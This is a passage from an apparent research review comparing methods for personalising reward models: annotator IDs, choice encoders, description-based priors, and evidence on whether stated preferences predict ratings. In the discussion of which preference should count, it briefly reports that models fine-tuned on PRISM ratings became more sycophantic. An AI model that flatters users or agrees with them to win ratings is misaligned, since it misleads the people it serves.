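| PAL-B, large version | 10 | 92.8% | 91.6% |

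The gain of 36 percentage points comes from comparing a model that is given ten choices from each new user with one that is given none. P-DPO matches the pooled model at 55.3% because it uses a generic embedding for new users. A fairer baseline, which P-DPO's design allows, would freeze its five shared vectors and fit new weights to each user's same ten choices.

The two methods also had different test sets. Li and colleagues tested on comparisons from all the workers outside their top ten. Chen and colleagues kept only the 31 of those workers who had at least 100 comparisons, and reassigned the workers' simulated tastes.

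The task was also easy to personalise. The two prototypes' weights add up to 1, so only one number has to be fitted for each new user, and every simulated choice reveals the user's type. Going from 10 choices to 100 raised PAL-B's accuracy only from 91.6% to 92.0%. With the same data, the large version of PAL-A scored 90.0% on seen users but only 73.4% on unseen users after 10 choices and 74.4% after 100, so a good result on seen users does not guarantee that the fitting step works for new ones.

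### Encoding the choices in one pass

Fitting weights requires solving a small optimisation problem for every new person. An encoder avoids this because it learns during training to turn a set of choices into a user vector. The person still has to supply the choices, but the system runs the network only once.

In VPL, a language model first converts each prompt and response into a vector. A small network combines the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses, and an attention layer merges the results for all of the person's choices into q, the distribution from which the reward model draws the user vector z. For each new pair, training minimises

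−ln σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) + KL(q ‖ p).

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from a fixed starting distribution p, which is the same for everyone. It keeps the encoder close to p unless a person's choices justify moving away. If this term dominates, the encoder returns the same distribution for everyone and VPL becomes a pooled model. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that this happens when people supply few choices.

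*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* tested its method, VPL, on simulated users who cared about particular qualities of a response. With two types of user, a small VPL model was 74.8% accurate and a pooled model 49.8%. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. Barreto and colleagues point out that because the test users belonged to the same types as the training users, this measures generalisation to new prompts, not to new people. When they reproduced the four-type test, their reward-feature model scored 61.6%, practically the same as VPL.

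Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), combines an encoder with shared reward functions. It works in three steps:

1. The encoder turns each of the person's choices into a bell curve, with a mean for the taste that the choice suggests and a variance for how uncertain that is.
2. VRF multiplies the curves together, which gives the more certain choices more influence. If two choices suggest values of 1 and 3 on some dimension, with variances of 1 and 4, the combined value is (1/1 + 3/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 1.4 and its variance is 0.8.
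3. VRF compares the result with K shared curves, one for each reward function, and gives more weight to the functions whose curves are closer.

Lee and colleagues trained VRF and several other methods on the same small language model and tested each on seen and unseen users. They used the most diverse setting of PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users built from reward models. The TL;DR models had 150 comparisons from each seen worker. LoRe, another 2025 method, has essentially the same form as PReF.

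| Method | PersonalLLM, seen | PersonalLLM, unseen | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.3% | 90.5% | 61.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% | 58.7% | 56.7% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% | 61.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% | 62.3% | 61.0% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% | 63.3% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 61.6% |

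On PersonalLLM, PReF scored 94.4% on seen users but 81.1% on unseen ones, well below the pooled model. The methods in the table have a gap of 2 points or less between seen and unseen users, but this is not very impressive because most of them barely beat the pooled model on either group and VPL never does. PRISM has only a few conversations per participant, which makes individual weights hard to estimate, and VRF beats the pooled model by 1.4 points for new people there.

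That advantage depends on VRF's training loss, which moves a prediction towards 50% when the reward functions that matter to a user give conflicting predictions about a pair. When Lee and colleagues replaced this loss with the ordinary one, accuracy on unseen PRISM users fell to 58.1%, below the pooled model's. Across seen and unseen PRISM users, the full version's predicted probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the pooled model.

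Other teams rank the methods differently. When Shenfeld and colleagues simulated 84 users with two traits each, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85% after 5, 10 and 20 choices from a new user. VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%, and PAL scored 56%, 59% and 61%. The paper calls these figures win rates in one place and a measure of prediction quality in another. PAL is far ahead of the other methods in its own paper, far behind them in PReF's and in the middle in VRF's. Each team's own method scored highest in nearly every comparison, so the choice of data and the effort spent on tuning probably matter as much as the design.

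The encoders handle new users faster than the methods that fit weights. Lee and colleagues measured less than 1 millisecond per new user for the encoders and 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods that fit weights, not counting the time the language model takes to process the choices. For a million users, that is under 10 minutes for VRF and over 30 hours for PReF.

### Starting from a description and correcting it

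A description is available immediately but may be wrong, while choices become informative only as they accumulate. A model can use both by writing the user's embedding as

e_u = g(text_u) + o_u,

where g is a network that turns the description into a starting embedding and o_u is a personal correction learned from choices. The correction starts at zero, so a new person gets exactly what the description predicts. P-RLHF's offset design has the same structure with e_0 in place of g(text_u), which means that everyone starts from the same point.

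The correction should grow with the amount of data. In the simplest case, where the model has to estimate a single number about the person, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − s) × (what the description predicts) + s × (what the choices show), with s = n / (n + k).

Here n is the number of choices and k is a constant. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an estimate based on little data towards a default. Suppose a description predicts that someone will pick the longer answer 40% of the time, but they pick it 80% of the time. If k is 10, the description counts for as much as ten choices, so the estimate is 53% after 5 choices, 60% after 10, and 72% after 40.

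The right value of k depends on how good the description is:

k = (variance of one person's choices) / (variance between people with the same description).

If people who match the description differ from one another by a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, k is about 10, meaning the description counts as much as about 10 of the person's own choices. If the description is vague and the standard deviation is 30 points, k is less than 2, so two choices are enough to outweigh the description. A developer can estimate k from raters who supplied both a description and choices.

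In a neural network, a penalty on the size of o_u has the same effect, since it takes many consistent choices to justify a large correction. For shared reward functions, only the penalty in the fitting step needs to change. PReF's penalty, ‖w‖², pulls the weights towards zero, so with no choices the model rates any two responses equally. Replacing it with ‖w − g(text_u)‖² pulls the weights towards those predicted from the description instead.

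This design is older than reward models. Recommender systems have to suggest films to subscribers who have not rated any, which is known as the cold-start problem. By 2009, researchers in that field were predicting a new user's vector from attributes such as age and correcting it as ratings came in. Shenfeld and colleagues treat learning φ and the weights as a form of matrix factorisation, a standard technique for recommending products.

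### Evidence for the combination

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of combining annotator identity with written descriptions for a reward, using P-DPO models trained on PRISM. They placed the user's soft tokens next to the text, which included demographics and stated preferences, and left the language model to combine them rather than adding a correction to the description's embedding. The baseline was ordinary DPO with the same text but no IDs, and GPT-4o judged the answers while role-playing the participant.

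| Model compared with text alone | Test | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| IDs alone | 76 samples from 20 users | 51% |
| IDs and text | 76 samples from 20 users | 62% |
| IDs alone | 256 conversation turns from 70 users | 65% |

The first two rows suggest that IDs and text are about equally good and that the combination beats both. But with 76 samples, each figure has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Li and colleagues also counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. IDs alone did as well in the larger test as the combination did in the smaller one, and there is no result for the combination in the larger test. Half of the 20 users were absent from the training data, so the model with IDs had only the generic embedding for them.

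Studies of annotators' ratings offer little more support. Adding IDs to demographics greatly reduced the error in *Jury Learning*, but Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics added nothing useful once the model had the ID. Both results concern raters with many ratings in the training data, and under the shrinkage formula a description should hardly matter for them. Combining a description with a person's choices should help most when the person has made roughly one to twenty choices. None of these studies plots accuracy against the number of choices from new people, with and without their descriptions, which would be needed to test this.

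### Why the number of raters limits accuracy on new people

All the methods that use choices depend on a set of reward functions or an encoder learned from earlier raters. Collecting more choices from the same raters improves the reward functions or encoder only up to a point.

Barreto and colleagues proved a bound that shows this. Suppose that a developer draws m raters at random from the population and collects n choices from each. Let A be the average variance of the model's loss within one person's choices, and B the variance between people's average losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a given model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population is at most

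(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

Collecting more choices per rater shrinks A/n but does not change B, so the bound does not approach zero if the number of raters is fixed. Adding raters does bring the bound toward zero, at a rate of about 1/√m for m raters.

As in an opinion poll, asking ten people a thousand questions each gives detailed information about those ten people but not about the country. With m people making n choices each, the standard error of the average loss is √(A/(mn) + B/m). Suppose that A is 0.09, B is 0.01 and the budget is 10,000 choices.

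| Raters | Choices per rater | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.003 |

Even a million choices from the same ten raters would leave the error at 0.032. The bound is lowest with one choice per rater, but a personalised model needs several choices from each person. In this example, going from ten choices per rater to one lowers the bound very little. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the 500 new users rose with the number of training raters, which is consistent with the theory.

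Chen and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified version of PAL, in which the network is linear and the responses are random points on a sphere. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error on a new person is at most

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / m),

where D is the number of dimensions that describe a response, K the number of prototypes, N the number of training users and m the number of choices from each person. The first part comes from errors in the shared functions and shrinks only as the number of training users grows. The second comes from errors in the new person's weights and shrinks as that person makes more choices. The number of choices needed from a new person therefore grows with K, which can be as low as two, and not with D, which is often in the hundreds.

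These results suggest that data like PRISM's, with a few choices from each of many raters, is better for learning what people's tastes have in common. The TL;DR subset, which has many comparisons from only ten workers, is better for learning those workers' embeddings.

Both proofs assume that new people come from the same population as the raters, and extra raters help less if they all resemble one another. PAL cannot represent a person whose taste lies outside the range of its prototypes. If every prototype prefers long answers, no blend of them will prefer short ones. Reward features allow negative weights, so they could represent someone who prefers short answers by reversing the weight on length, provided the training raters disagreed about length enough for the model to learn it as a separate feature.

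## Testing whether stated preferences predict choices

In the last section's hypothetical example, people who preferred short answers were twice as likely as others to ask for brevity, and this ratio determined how strong the request was as evidence of that preference. For real people, the strength of the link between stated preferences and choices has to be estimated from data. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues measured it for 1,396 PRISM participants, who had rated 29,347 responses to their opening prompts.

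### Seven priorities and the weight on length

People stated their preferences by using survey sliders to rate the importance of seven qualities: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, a range of viewpoints, and fit with the person's own values. Because most people rated nearly everything as important, Chen and colleagues converted the ratings into relative priorities by subtracting each person's average and dividing by that person's standard deviation. If someone's ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, a 95 for factuality becomes a relative priority of 1.5.

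They also measured twelve features of each response's text. Seven were meant to match the qualities in the survey. For example, the number of figures and capitalised words stood for factuality, and cautionary phrases stood for safety. The other five, including length, had no counterpart in the survey. They compared only responses to the same prompt, and controlled for which language model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen.

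| Feature | Matching survey question | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Validation phrases ("great question") | None | +0.09 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safety | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings. Half of the responses had 57 words or fewer, so a longer one often said more, and the result does not show that people want very long answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found a similar pattern in models newer than the 2023 ones. Across 291 clear preferences between answers from models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, extra headings and greater length were the two strongest predictors of the preferred answer.

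To test the stated priorities, Chen and colleagues let the weight on each feature vary from person to person:

weight of person i on feature k = β_k + γ_k × S_ik,

where S_ik is the person's relative priority for the matching quality. If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. Averaged over the seven qualities, it was 0.09 rating points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so the priorities did not detectably predict the weights.

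The text features may have been poor measures of the qualities. After each conversation, participants had rated their favourite opening response on the same seven qualities. These ratings were almost unrelated to the features meant to match factuality, helpfulness and safety, but people did see longer responses as more factual. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two measures based on perceptions.

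| Measure of each quality | Average γ |
|---|---|
| One text feature designed to match it | 0.08 |
| All twelve features, weighted by how well they predict people's perceptions | 0.42 |
| Other participants' average perception of the language model that wrote the response | 0.93 |

By the last measure, people who placed a high priority on safety gave higher ratings to models that others had found safe. A general liking for good models does not fully explain this, because pairing each priority with the wrong quality lowered the average to −0.06.

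Even so, 0.93 points is small on a 100-point scale, and the ratings within a typical conversation spanned 52 points. The measure also describes a language model as a whole, so it could help to choose a chatbot for someone. But a reward model often has to rank two responses written by the same language model. Both would then have the same perceived safety, so the measure would not help to rank them.

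### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants could also write feedback after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched this feedback for requests about length, including complaints that an answer was too long or needed more detail. They found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer answers at least once.

These requests correlated with the weight that people gave to length. For someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations and never asked for longer ones, the model estimates a length weight of roughly 2.5 instead of 5.6. Requests from earlier conversations alone also predicted later ratings. The relative priorities added no detectable information about length once the model had the requests.

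The evidence has two weaknesses. The search rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder identified. Requests also had no detectable link with the ratings in the same conversation, where one might expect the closest match. This may be because the feedback covered the whole conversation, while the ratings covered only its first turn.

Requests about length are stated preferences, like the slider ratings, but they concern a property that a model can measure directly, and people made them after seeing real answers. A user description that includes "keep it short" may therefore be more useful than one that ranks factuality above creativity.

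### How much the predictions improved

Chen and colleagues then took participants with at least four conversations and predicted which of two responses to the same prompt each person had rated higher. A pooled model that used the text features, the identity of the language model and the position on the screen was right 65.8% of the time. The table shows how accuracy changed when they added information about the person, and when they improved the pooled model instead.

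| Addition | Source | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Written feedback on other conversations | Statements | +0.13 |
| Taste for particular language models | Choices | +0.13 |
| Similarity of the response to the person's system string | Statements | +0.06 |
| Priorities, combined with perceptions of each language model | Statements | +0.02 |
| Personal weights on the text features | Choices | −0.02 |
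| Priorities, combined with text features | Statements | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | Statements | −0.55 |
| A more flexible pooled model | No personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 points is one more correct prediction in about 770. Of the personal additions, only the written feedback produced a gain with a confidence interval entirely above zero, and with a dozen comparisons that could be due to chance. The more flexible pooled model, which could capture interactions between features, made one more correct prediction in 90.

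A language model might do better than these figures with the same information. The analysis used the system strings only to measure how similar they were to each response, which would miss the meaning of "don't take sides". PLUS gained about 3 points on PRISM with its summaries of past conversations, but it was compared with a pooled model that scored lower on a different selection of pairs. The gain may be smaller against a stronger baseline.

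### Why people can differ when their estimates are useless

Past ratings improved the predictions no more than statements did, although people's preferences differed. The average weight on length was 0.23 standard deviations of a person's ratings, and Chen and colleagues estimated that this weight varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal, and some prefer longer responses more than twice as strongly as the average person does.

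The weights estimated for individual participants were unreliable. Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's weights twice, once from a random half of the participant's conversations and once from the other half. Across the twelve features, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Each estimate is the person's true weight plus an error. If τ is the standard deviation of the true weights and e is that of the errors, the correlation between the halves is

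r = τ² / (τ² + e²), which gives e = τ × √(1/r − 1).

When Chen and colleagues simulated participants who differed as much as their model implied, r was 0.044 for length. At that value, the errors in the estimates are about 4.7 times as large as the real differences between people, so the estimates are almost useless for identifying who likes long answers.

The differences can still be detected across the group. Suppose 1,300 people each toss a coin ten times, and some of the coins are slightly biased. The number of heads will vary a little more from person to person than it would if all the coins were fair, and 1,300 records are enough to detect the extra variation. But ten tosses are too few to show whether any one person's coin is biased.

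The shrinkage formula from the last section gives a person's own data the weight n / (n + k), where n is the number of conversations. If three conversations deserve a weight of 4.4%, then k is about 65. Six conversations would then get a weight of about 8%, with the rest going to the population average, and it would take about 65 conversations for the person's own data to count for half.

The stable differences may not exist. The evidence for them depends on a statistical model with fairly strong assumptions, and a method with weaker assumptions could not rule out that everyone gives length the same weight.

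### Readers with 100 comparisons each

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected more data per person, which should help. Sixty readers first answered a survey about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they look for in a text. Each then compared 100 pairs of passages of about 150 words, mostly from novels, stories and poems. That is about 17 times as many separate judgements as a PRISM participant made, since each PRISM participant judged responses to about six prompts. The readers also did not choose the passages' subjects by writing prompts, which removes one way of confusing taste with topic.

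Three readers judged each pair, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance. Chung and colleagues fine-tuned a separate small language model for each reader on 90 pairs and tested it on the other ten. These personal models were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 67.7% for a collective model trained to predict the three readers' majority vote.

The 8-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of personalising, because the two models predicted different things. Chung and colleagues also evaluated each model after each of ten rounds of training and reported the best test result. If they picked the best round separately for every test set of ten pairs, luck could have raised the personal model's score a great deal. A model that guessed at random, with ten independent tries at ten pairs, would have an average best score of 74%. Successive rounds of training are far from independent,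 so any real inflation is smaller, but luck could have raised the collective model's score much less, because its test sets had about 200 pairs.

A simpler personal model, which did not involve this choice, scored 62.4%. That changes the comparison with statements.

| Model | Information about the reader | Accuracy for known readers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model, one per reader | 90 choices | 75.7% |
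| Logistic regression, one per reader | 90 choices | 62.4% |
| o4-mini, prompted | A profile inferred from 90 choices | 61.4% |
| o4-mini, prompted | Survey answers and demographics | 61.4% |
| o4-mini, prompted | Both of these | 61.3% |
| Logistic regression with weights predicted from the survey | Survey answers and demographics | 62.4% |
| Fine-tuned language model, shared by all readers | Survey answers and demographics, plus other readers' choices | 54.4% |

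Chung and colleagues conclude that statements were of limited use, which is right if the first row is reliable. In the other rows, statements and choices perform about equally well. The logistic regression that took its weights from the survey even reached 63.4% accuracy on readers outside its training data. However, it also learned weights shared by all readers, and there is no result for those weights alone, so general taste may account for much of its accuracy.

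### Measuring usable information

Accuracy is a coarse measure of what a description is worth, because it registers only the predictions that switch from one response to the other. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used a finer one. They trained one model to predict ratings without any information about the rater and another with some information u, such as demographics. On raters absent from training, they then calculated

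usable information = average of −ln p(rating | item) − average of −ln p(rating | item, u).

This is the drop in loss when the model learns u. The penalty has the same form as the reward-model loss, so the measure also works for pairs of responses.

The last section's example shows how usable information differs from accuracy. Knowing whether someone had asked for brevity left accuracy at 62%, since the model picked the long answer either way. But it improved the model's probability estimates, lowering the average loss from 0.664 to 0.651, so the request carries 0.013 units of usable information. Knowing one past choice instead lowers the loss to 0.613, so that choice carries 0.051 units, about four times as much.

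Whether information is usable depends on the model. If a language model cannot use someone's job to predict which answers they prefer, the job carries no usable information for that model, even if a better model could make the prediction.

Sorensen and colleagues compared demographics, past ratings in the prompt, and value profiles, which are descriptions of a person's values that Gemini 1.5 Pro inferred from those same ratings. Past ratings carried the most information, and on the four large datasets the profiles kept more than 70% of it. One of the four has no human raters and contains moral judgements that follow from particular values, such as a duty or a right. The evidence about people therefore comes from the other three, which cover political and social opinions, hate speech, and the toxicity of chatbot replies.

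Demographics generally added little, except in the survey of opinions in the United States, where party and ideology predict a person's other answers fairly well. In that survey, demographics carried more information than the value profiles.

PRISM was one of two smaller datasets in the study, and its results were too noisy for firm conclusions. The 70% figure therefore comes from tasks in which people rate or answer one item at a time, and it may not hold for choices between two chatbot responses.

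### Both sources and both formats in one experiment

The value profiles are derived from people's choices, so comparing them with the ratings shows what is lost in text, but not how well people describe their own preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested both questions with the same 267 people in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, though in a setting very different from chatbots.

Each participant made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. With those choices still in view, participants wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. They then made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. An AI's choice could determine a participant's bonus, so participants had a reason to write useful instructions.

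| Information given to Claude | Source | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | Statements | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | Choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | Choices | 74% |

Turning the choices into text had almost no effect, since the difference between 73% and 74% was within the margin of error. Changing the source while keeping the format made a small but clear difference of about 2 points. People's instructions still closed most of the gap between having no information and having the full set of choices. Two well-chosen lotteries were enough to match the instructions.

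Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the human ones, so some of its advantage may come from effort rather than insight. Lotteries are also an easy case for learning from choices. A standard economic model that describes each person mainly by their attitude to risk did as well as Claude, at 75%. A person's taste in chatbot answers has more dimensions and would take more choices to learn.

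The averages hide large differences between people. Choices were the better predictor for 46% of participants, instructions were better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage for people whose decisions broke the usual rules of rational choice. For example, some preferred a sure prize to a gamble on a larger one, but switched to the larger prize when the chance of winning each prize fell by the same proportion. A rule that explains both decisions is hard to put into words.

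### Why statements and choices disagree

One possible reason is that people do not know what drives their choices. Chen and colleagues cite a 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people explain their judgements with plausible theories about what should have mattered. The reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices fit this idea, because they closely followed participants' impressions of the response but hardly followed its measured length. But someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be reporting the impression correctly, without realising that the length helped to create it. The lottery experiment gives more direct evidence that people describe themselves poorly, although the effect was only a few points.

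The PRISM data better support mismatched measurement as an explanation. Chen and colleagues found almost no link between priorities and ratings when they measured qualities by counting words, but found one when they used other people's perceptions. Some of that increase may come from averaging, since perceptions pooled from many people contain less error than a single text feature. A reward model built on a large language model might do better than word counts because it can judge whether a response seems factual, but it would still have to learn what a particular person means by "factual".

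The weight people give a quality also depends on context. In PRISM, the weight on length varied as much between one person's conversations as between people, and it was higher for long prompts and controversial subjects. The weight on relevance to the prompt varied considerably between conversations but hardly at all between people. Neither a slider that people set once nor a single set of weights learned from their past choices can capture this kind of variation.

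The remaining explanation is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, and ten of them repeated some of the comparisons three days later. These ten preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

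As with the inconsistent annotators described earlier, a perfect model of these people could have an accuracy above their own agreement rate. If every mismatch is a reversal, a mismatch rate of 32% means that each choice departs from the person's usual view about 20% of the time, so the best possible accuracy is about 80%. This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people and 75 comparisons, and other kinds of question give different results. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On repeated pairs, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

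If PRISM ratings are about as consistent as the repeated ChatGPT comparisons, noise limits prediction accuracy to about 80%, well above the pooled model's 65.8%. Noise would then explain why it is hard to infer a person's preferences from a few choices, but predictions could still improve.

Noise does not always average out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers argue that some people have no settled opinion on a question and answer only because they are asked. A user embedding trained on such answers would record a preference the person does not have.

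These explanations have different remedies. Asking people directly about length and format would reduce the measurement mismatch, and describing the current task would supply the context. Repeating some comparisons would show how much of the remaining gap is noise. Better self-descriptions are harder to get, but the lottery experiment suggests that an AI could draft them from people's choices.

### Which preference should count

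A user might write "tell me when I'm wrong" and then give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. These tests don't settle what a reward model should do when it can predict a choice that contradicts the person's own statement.

The argument for following the choices is that they involve trade-offs. People can rate factuality, safety and creativity all as important, but someone who has to pick between a careful answer and a lively one must give something up. Statements can also be vague, and people may write down preferences they wish they had. Ellis and Huang mention social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, as one reason statements mislead.

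Choices have their own biases. Length can make an answer seem more thorough than it is, and a rater may enjoy being agreed with but regret it later. When Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned models on PRISM ratings, the models became wordier and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. Chen and colleagues found that stock phrases such as "great question" had almost no effect on PRISM ratings, so the flattery that people reward may be subtler. However, they did not measure agreement with the user's opinions.

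Economists who use revealed preference usually treat choices as the better evidence of what people want. But Ellis and Huang note that a small number of choices is compatible with many different preferences, and that present bias, in which people give too much weight to immediate rewards, makes the true preference unclear. Sen's distinction between choice and preference applies to the user who asked for criticism. This person can choose the agreeable answer each time and still prefer, all things considered, an assistant that points out mistakes.

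Preferences also change, and a record of choices does not show why. Over several sessions, some participants in the kidney study came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired, in which case a model should learn from their early choices. They may instead have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later choices the better guide. The researchers concluded that choices alone could not tell these possibilities apart and that people would have to explain their reasons.

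The training method often determines whether a model follows stated preferences or past choices, without anyone deciding which it should follow. A reward model trained on people's choices may learn to discount requests for criticism or brevity, while a prompted model is more likely to take them literally. When Ellis and Huang gave general-purpose models instructions and past choices that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

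Letting users decide whether an AI should work from their instructions or their choices would give them control but would not ensure accurate predictions. Participants in the lottery experiment could make this decision, and when one source was better, they picked it 56% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest using both by having a model infer a profile from someone's choices, which the person then reads and corrects. They compare this with reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two fit together. The user in the example might read "prefers answers that agree with their views" and delete it, or they might decide that the description is fair and that they do want encouragement when discussing their own writing.

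This approach needs a profile that people can read, which a user embedding does not provide, and people may find it intrusive to see guesses about their values. It also needs a different measure of success, because the reward model may predict the user's ratings less well after they delete the line about agreement, and the standard test would count that as a loss. A fairer test would show people both answers again, point out any errors or flattery, and ask which one they would rather have received.

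## Comparing the two approaches side by side

Few studies have compared annotator IDs with user descriptions, and in most of those the two models also differed in some other way. For example, only one model had been trained on people's choices, or one wrote longer answers. Such differences can easily affect the results more than the personal information does.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison holds four things fixed:

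- **The backbone**, which is the language model that both versions start from.
- **The training data.** A model that trains on people's choices learns what most people like, which can help it more than a good description helps an untrained model.
- **The amount of information about each person.** An embedding learned from 2,000 choices has an unfair advantage over a 40-word system prompt. Text and choices have no common unit, so the nearest equivalent is the user's effort, such as ten minutes of writing against ten minutes of rating.
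- **Response length.** People tend to prefer longer answers, so a model that writes more may win for that reason alone. For a reward model that only ranks existing answers, a developer can check accuracy on pairs of similar length.

The comparison also needs four models: one pooled, one with IDs, one with descriptions and one with both. Suppose the ID model correctly predicts 66% of choices and the description model 63%. If the pooled model predicts 58%, both kinds of information are useful. If it predicts 65.5%, the ID adds almost nothing and the description lowers accuracy. The model with both shows whether the description contains any information that the person's choices do not.

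In their experiment on rating tasks, Orlikowski and colleagues built all four models on the same backbone and tested them on both known and new annotators. However, the annotators rated single texts, and the descriptions contained only demographics.

### Adding IDs to a model that reads the user's text

Li and colleagues came close to this design in the PRISM test described earlier. Every model started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and learned from the same 6,431 examples. The baseline received each user's text but no IDs, so it was a trained description model. The main P-RLHF models received both the text and the IDs.

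GPT-4o judged the same 76 comparisons for each of three versions of the model. The version with ten shared vectors won 47 (the 62% reported earlier), the one with personal offsets won 49 (64%), and the one with 100 shared vectors won 50 (66%). These differences are too small to show which design is best.

GPT-4o also compared the models' answers with the ones users had chosen in PRISM. The P-RLHF models won 61% to 62% of these comparisons and the baseline won 42%.

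The win rates count a tie as a win for both sides, which inflates them. The model with ten shared vectors won or tied 47 comparisons and lost 29. If ten of the 47 were ties, it would have won 37 of the 66 comparisons that had a winner, or 56%.

The most direct test of the two approaches compares a version with IDs and no text to one trained on the same choices with text and no IDs. The ID version won or tied 39 of the 76 comparisons (51%) and lost 37, so if three or more were ties, it lost more often than it won. In the larger test with 70 users, its win rate was 65%.

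The 14-point gap between the two tests is about twice its standard error, so chance may explain some of it. The mix of users may also matter. Ten of the 20 users in the smaller test were unseen, and for them the ID model had only its generic embedding, while the other model had a description. Li and colleagues report a single figure for all 70 users in the larger test, so the effect on known users is unclear.

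Neither test included a pooled model without text, so if the ID model and the description model perform equally well, both may have learned about the user or only what people like in general.

The use of GPT-4o as the judge is another weakness. It played the role of each user after reading their demographics, stated preferences, feedback on the conversation and choices on other turns. It therefore had information from both sources, but it may have weighed them differently than the user would have.

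One example shows how a model can misuse a description. A user who had asked for a friendly AI and a good listener wrote that drinking alcohol is not a sin. The description model offered word games and creative writing "based on your preferences". The P-RLHF model asked why the user held this view.

### Asking the original participants

In *PRISM-X*, the people whose preferences the models were meant to match judged the answers themselves. In September 2025, 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

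- a base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training;
- a pooled model, made by training the base model with DPO on everyone's PRISM choices;
- an ID-based model, trained with P-RLHF on the same choices and using each participant's own embedding;
- a prompted model, which was an untrained Llama with a description of the participant in its system prompt.

The prompted model came in four versions, and each participant saw one of them. It had either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, and its description of the user contained either demographics alone or demographics and a profile written by GPT-4o.

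Each participant completed four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial issue and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each round, they wrote an opening prompt and picked the best of the four answers. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

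| Model | First choice | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-based | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The ID-based model scored only 1.46 points higher than the pooled model on the rating scale, which is about a quarter of its gain over the base model. The rest of the gain came from training on everyone's choices. Participants also picked the ID-based model first more often than the pooled model, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). After the full conversations, they ranked it above the pooled model an estimated 51% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%).

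Technical failures make the 1.46-point lead less certain. In about 7% of conversations, a model failed to answer at least once, most often the pooled model. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for these errors statistically. The lead fell to 0.9 points when they instead removed the affected conversations, and to 0.4 when they removed every participant who had seen an error. The lead in first choices held up better in these checks.

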